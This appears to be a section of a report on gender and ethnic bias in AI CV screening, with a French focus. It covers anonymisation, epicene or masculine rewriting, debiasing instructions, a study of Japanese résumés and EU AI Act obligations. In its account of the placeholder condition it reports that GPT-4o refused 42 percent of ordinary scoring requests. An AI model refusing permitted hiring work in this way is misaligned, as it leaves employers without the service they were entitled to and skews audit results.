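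Anonymising CVs had almost no effect on women on average, but the effect depended on the recruiter's gender. Male recruiters interviewed one woman in 27 and one man in five when CVs were named, and one woman in six and one man in 13 when they were anonymous. Female recruiters showed a weaker pattern in the opposite direction. These figures come from a smaller sample, because many recruiters didn't answer the survey. Behaghel and colleagues warn that a woman's job titles could still reveal her gender. Surprisingly, removing the name still had an effect, perhaps because busy recruiters overlooked the feminine endings, which a model would process along with every other word.

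### The debate in 2026

A law of 31 March 2006 made anonymous CVs compulsory in firms with more than 50 employees, but no government published the decree needed to apply it. In 2015 France dropped the obligation and left the choice to employers.

Two members of the National Assembly reopened the question in the summer of 2026, during a new national campaign of tests for hiring discrimination. On 30 June, Fanny Dombre Coste asked in *Recrutement et discriminations* whether the government would support new experiments, given the spread of AI in recruitment. On 14 July, Marie-Charlotte Garin proposed in *Prévention des discriminations à l'embauche* a national strategy with anonymous CVs as a main element. Garin cites a report by the Maisons des Potes, an anti-racism federation, which argues that recruitment software can now anonymise applications automatically.

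That would remove a practical obstacle, since Pôle emploi had to hire staff to anonymise CVs during the trial. Garin also writes that experiments in France showed anonymous CVs to be effective, but the country's main randomised trial found the opposite for candidates of immigrant background. Software that deletes only names and addresses would also leave the six feminine words in the CV above.

### Neutral wording or one gender for everyone

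An organisation that wants to hide gender in French has to rewrite the text. It can use epicene wording or write every CV in the same grammatical gender, usually the masculine.

| Original | Epicene version | Masculine version |
|---|---|---|
| Directrice financière | Direction financière | Directeur financier |
| Diplômée en comptabilité | Diplôme de comptabilité | Diplômé en comptabilité |
| Trésorière d'un club de football féminin | Trésorerie d'un club de football | Trésorier d'un club de football féminin |
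| Rigoureuse et motivée | Rigueur et motivation | Rigoureux et motivé |

Gender-neutral wording can change the meaning. "Direction financière" can mean the finance department or the job of running it, so a model could mistake a finance director for someone who only worked in the department. "Responsable de la direction financière" (head of the finance department) avoids this, but a search for "directeur financier" may not find the CV as easily. The organisation also has to rewrite men's CVs in the same way, because if only women's CVs contain "direction", the neutral word becomes a cue, as "Fachkraft" did in German.

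The masculine version preserves the job's seniority and matches the wording of most French advertisements. This could help women in search systems that rank "développeuse" below "développeur". But the experiments with celebrity names found that the masculine isn't neutral for models, so a model may treat every applicant as a man. Details that suggest a woman, such as maternity leave, then contradict the grammar. The conversion can also introduce errors if a program changes words that agree with another noun, as in "une personne motivée".

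Either method makes a matched pair identical if the two versions differed only in gendered words. The disparity between them is then automatically zero, which doesn't prove that the remedy works on real CVs. The auditor should test whether a model can still guess gender from converted real CVs, and whether the system still finds the best candidates. An organisation can also score a masculine and a feminine version of each CV and average the two. This requires twice as many scoring runs but avoids treating every candidate as a man. In each case, recruiters should receive the original CV, so that nobody reads a woman's application in the masculine.

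### Telling the model to ignore gender and origin

Instructions take less work than rewriting, and an employer can use them with a commercial model whose inner workings it can't access. Huijzer and Chen compared five instructions with a plain request for a "yes" or "no", using their 70 decisions in Dutch and English. One stated rules of equal treatment, another stressed the consequences for the person, and a third told the model that it was an expert in unbiased decisions. The last two combined the rules with the expert role, and one of these also gave steps for identifying the relevant facts and using only those to decide.

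For each decision, the researchers measured the gap in the probability of "yes" between the most and least favoured groups. The longest instruction, which included rules, a role and steps, reduced this gap by 27 percent on average, so a gap of 10 percentage points would fall to about 7.3. Across all five instructions, the average reduction was 15 percent when the text stated the person's gender and background, but only 9 percent when it used a name. The smaller reduction for names is a drawback in hiring, where names are the more common cue.

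The 27 percent figure is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of five attempts. The gap in percentage points can also shrink simply because an instruction raises the model's probability of answering "yes" to nearly 100 percent for everybody.

Asking a model to explain its decisions doesn't reliably narrow the gap between groups. When Tan and colleagues asked for two or three sentences of reasons before each decision, the average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons. The gap narrowed for some models and widened for others, with no significant overall pattern.

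### The Japanese hiring study

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction and the removal of names in the same experiment. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 real American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, into the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared with 12 women's and 12 men's first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models assessed it for a senior and a junior role, such as doctor and nurse.

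60 résumés × 2 roles × 24 names × 5 models × 3 conditions = 43,200 requests

In the first condition, the prompt included the name and no special instruction. Women's names scored 0.162 points higher out of ten, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.121 to 0.203. Since the scores were whole numbers, this equals one extra point for about one woman in six. Women also scored 0.141 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and was not significant in Llama 3.3. The main estimate uses 2,976 pairs, although the design should produce 7,200, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

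The second condition added an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The average advantage for women was still 0.137 points. The preference weakened in GPT-4o and Gemini but strengthened in Llama, where it was now significant.

Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction produced no meaningful reduction, but their data don't rule one out. The estimated change ranges from a reduction of 0.068 points to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction may have removed up to about 40 percent of the preference. A reduction of 27 percent (0.044 points), as in the Dutch and English study, is within this range. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and neither found an instruction that removed most of the bias.

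In the third condition, a program replaced each name with a placeholder. It found every name, and the women's advantage fell from 0.139 points to about 0.004. (These figures exclude GPT-4o, which refused 42 percent of the requests with a placeholder.) But the women's and men's versions were now identical, so any remaining difference had to be random. The result confirms that the name was the only gender cue that differed between the versions. It doesn't show that deleting names would work on real applications, let alone French ones, because these contain other cues.

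Given these refusals, an employer who deletes names should check that the model still answers and that it doesn't refuse some groups of applicants more often than others.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Many employers will also have a legal reason to fix disparities. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI systems for recruitment as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, including CV search engines and CV-scoring models. The classification excludes systems for some minor tasks, unless they profile people.

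Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 10, the provider must examine the data used to train and test the system for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under Article 26, employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell candidates that it is in use. Employers who control the input data must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer who rewrites CVs before the system reads them should therefore ask the provider whether the system was designed for rewritten CVs.

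Under Article 25, employers can also become providers without intending to if they change the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to screen applicants.

Article 10(4) is the most important provision for multilingual audits. The data must reflect, as far as the system's purpose requires, the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. The paragraph doesn't mention language, but a provider would find it hard to argue that tests on English CVs alone are enough for a system that handles French ones, because the two languages mark gender so differently. Tests with CVs from France may also miss job titles that are common in Belgium.

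These duties should have applied from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring. The later date of 2 August 2028, also reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), is for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Existing discrimination law already applies to decisions made with AI. Article L. 1132-1 of the French Labour Code, for instance, prohibits excluding candidates because of their sex, origin or surname. It protects men as well as women, so a preference like the one in the Japanese study would also be a problem in France.

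Checking real applicants for bias by origin requires sensitive data. The EU's data protection regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, though gender isn't on its list of sensitive categories. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems make an exception where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The main conditions are:

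- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The provider limits reuse of the data, protects them with strong security and controls who has access.
- Nobody passes the data to other parties.
- The provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was necessary.

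The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to employers and to other AI systems. Anyone relying on it should check the final wording and, in France, the limits on ethnic statistics. The first condition makes matched pairs of invented applicants the natural starting point. A provider would need real data only for questions it can't answer with invented applicants, such as whether the system rejects more real candidates of North African origin than their qualifications explain.
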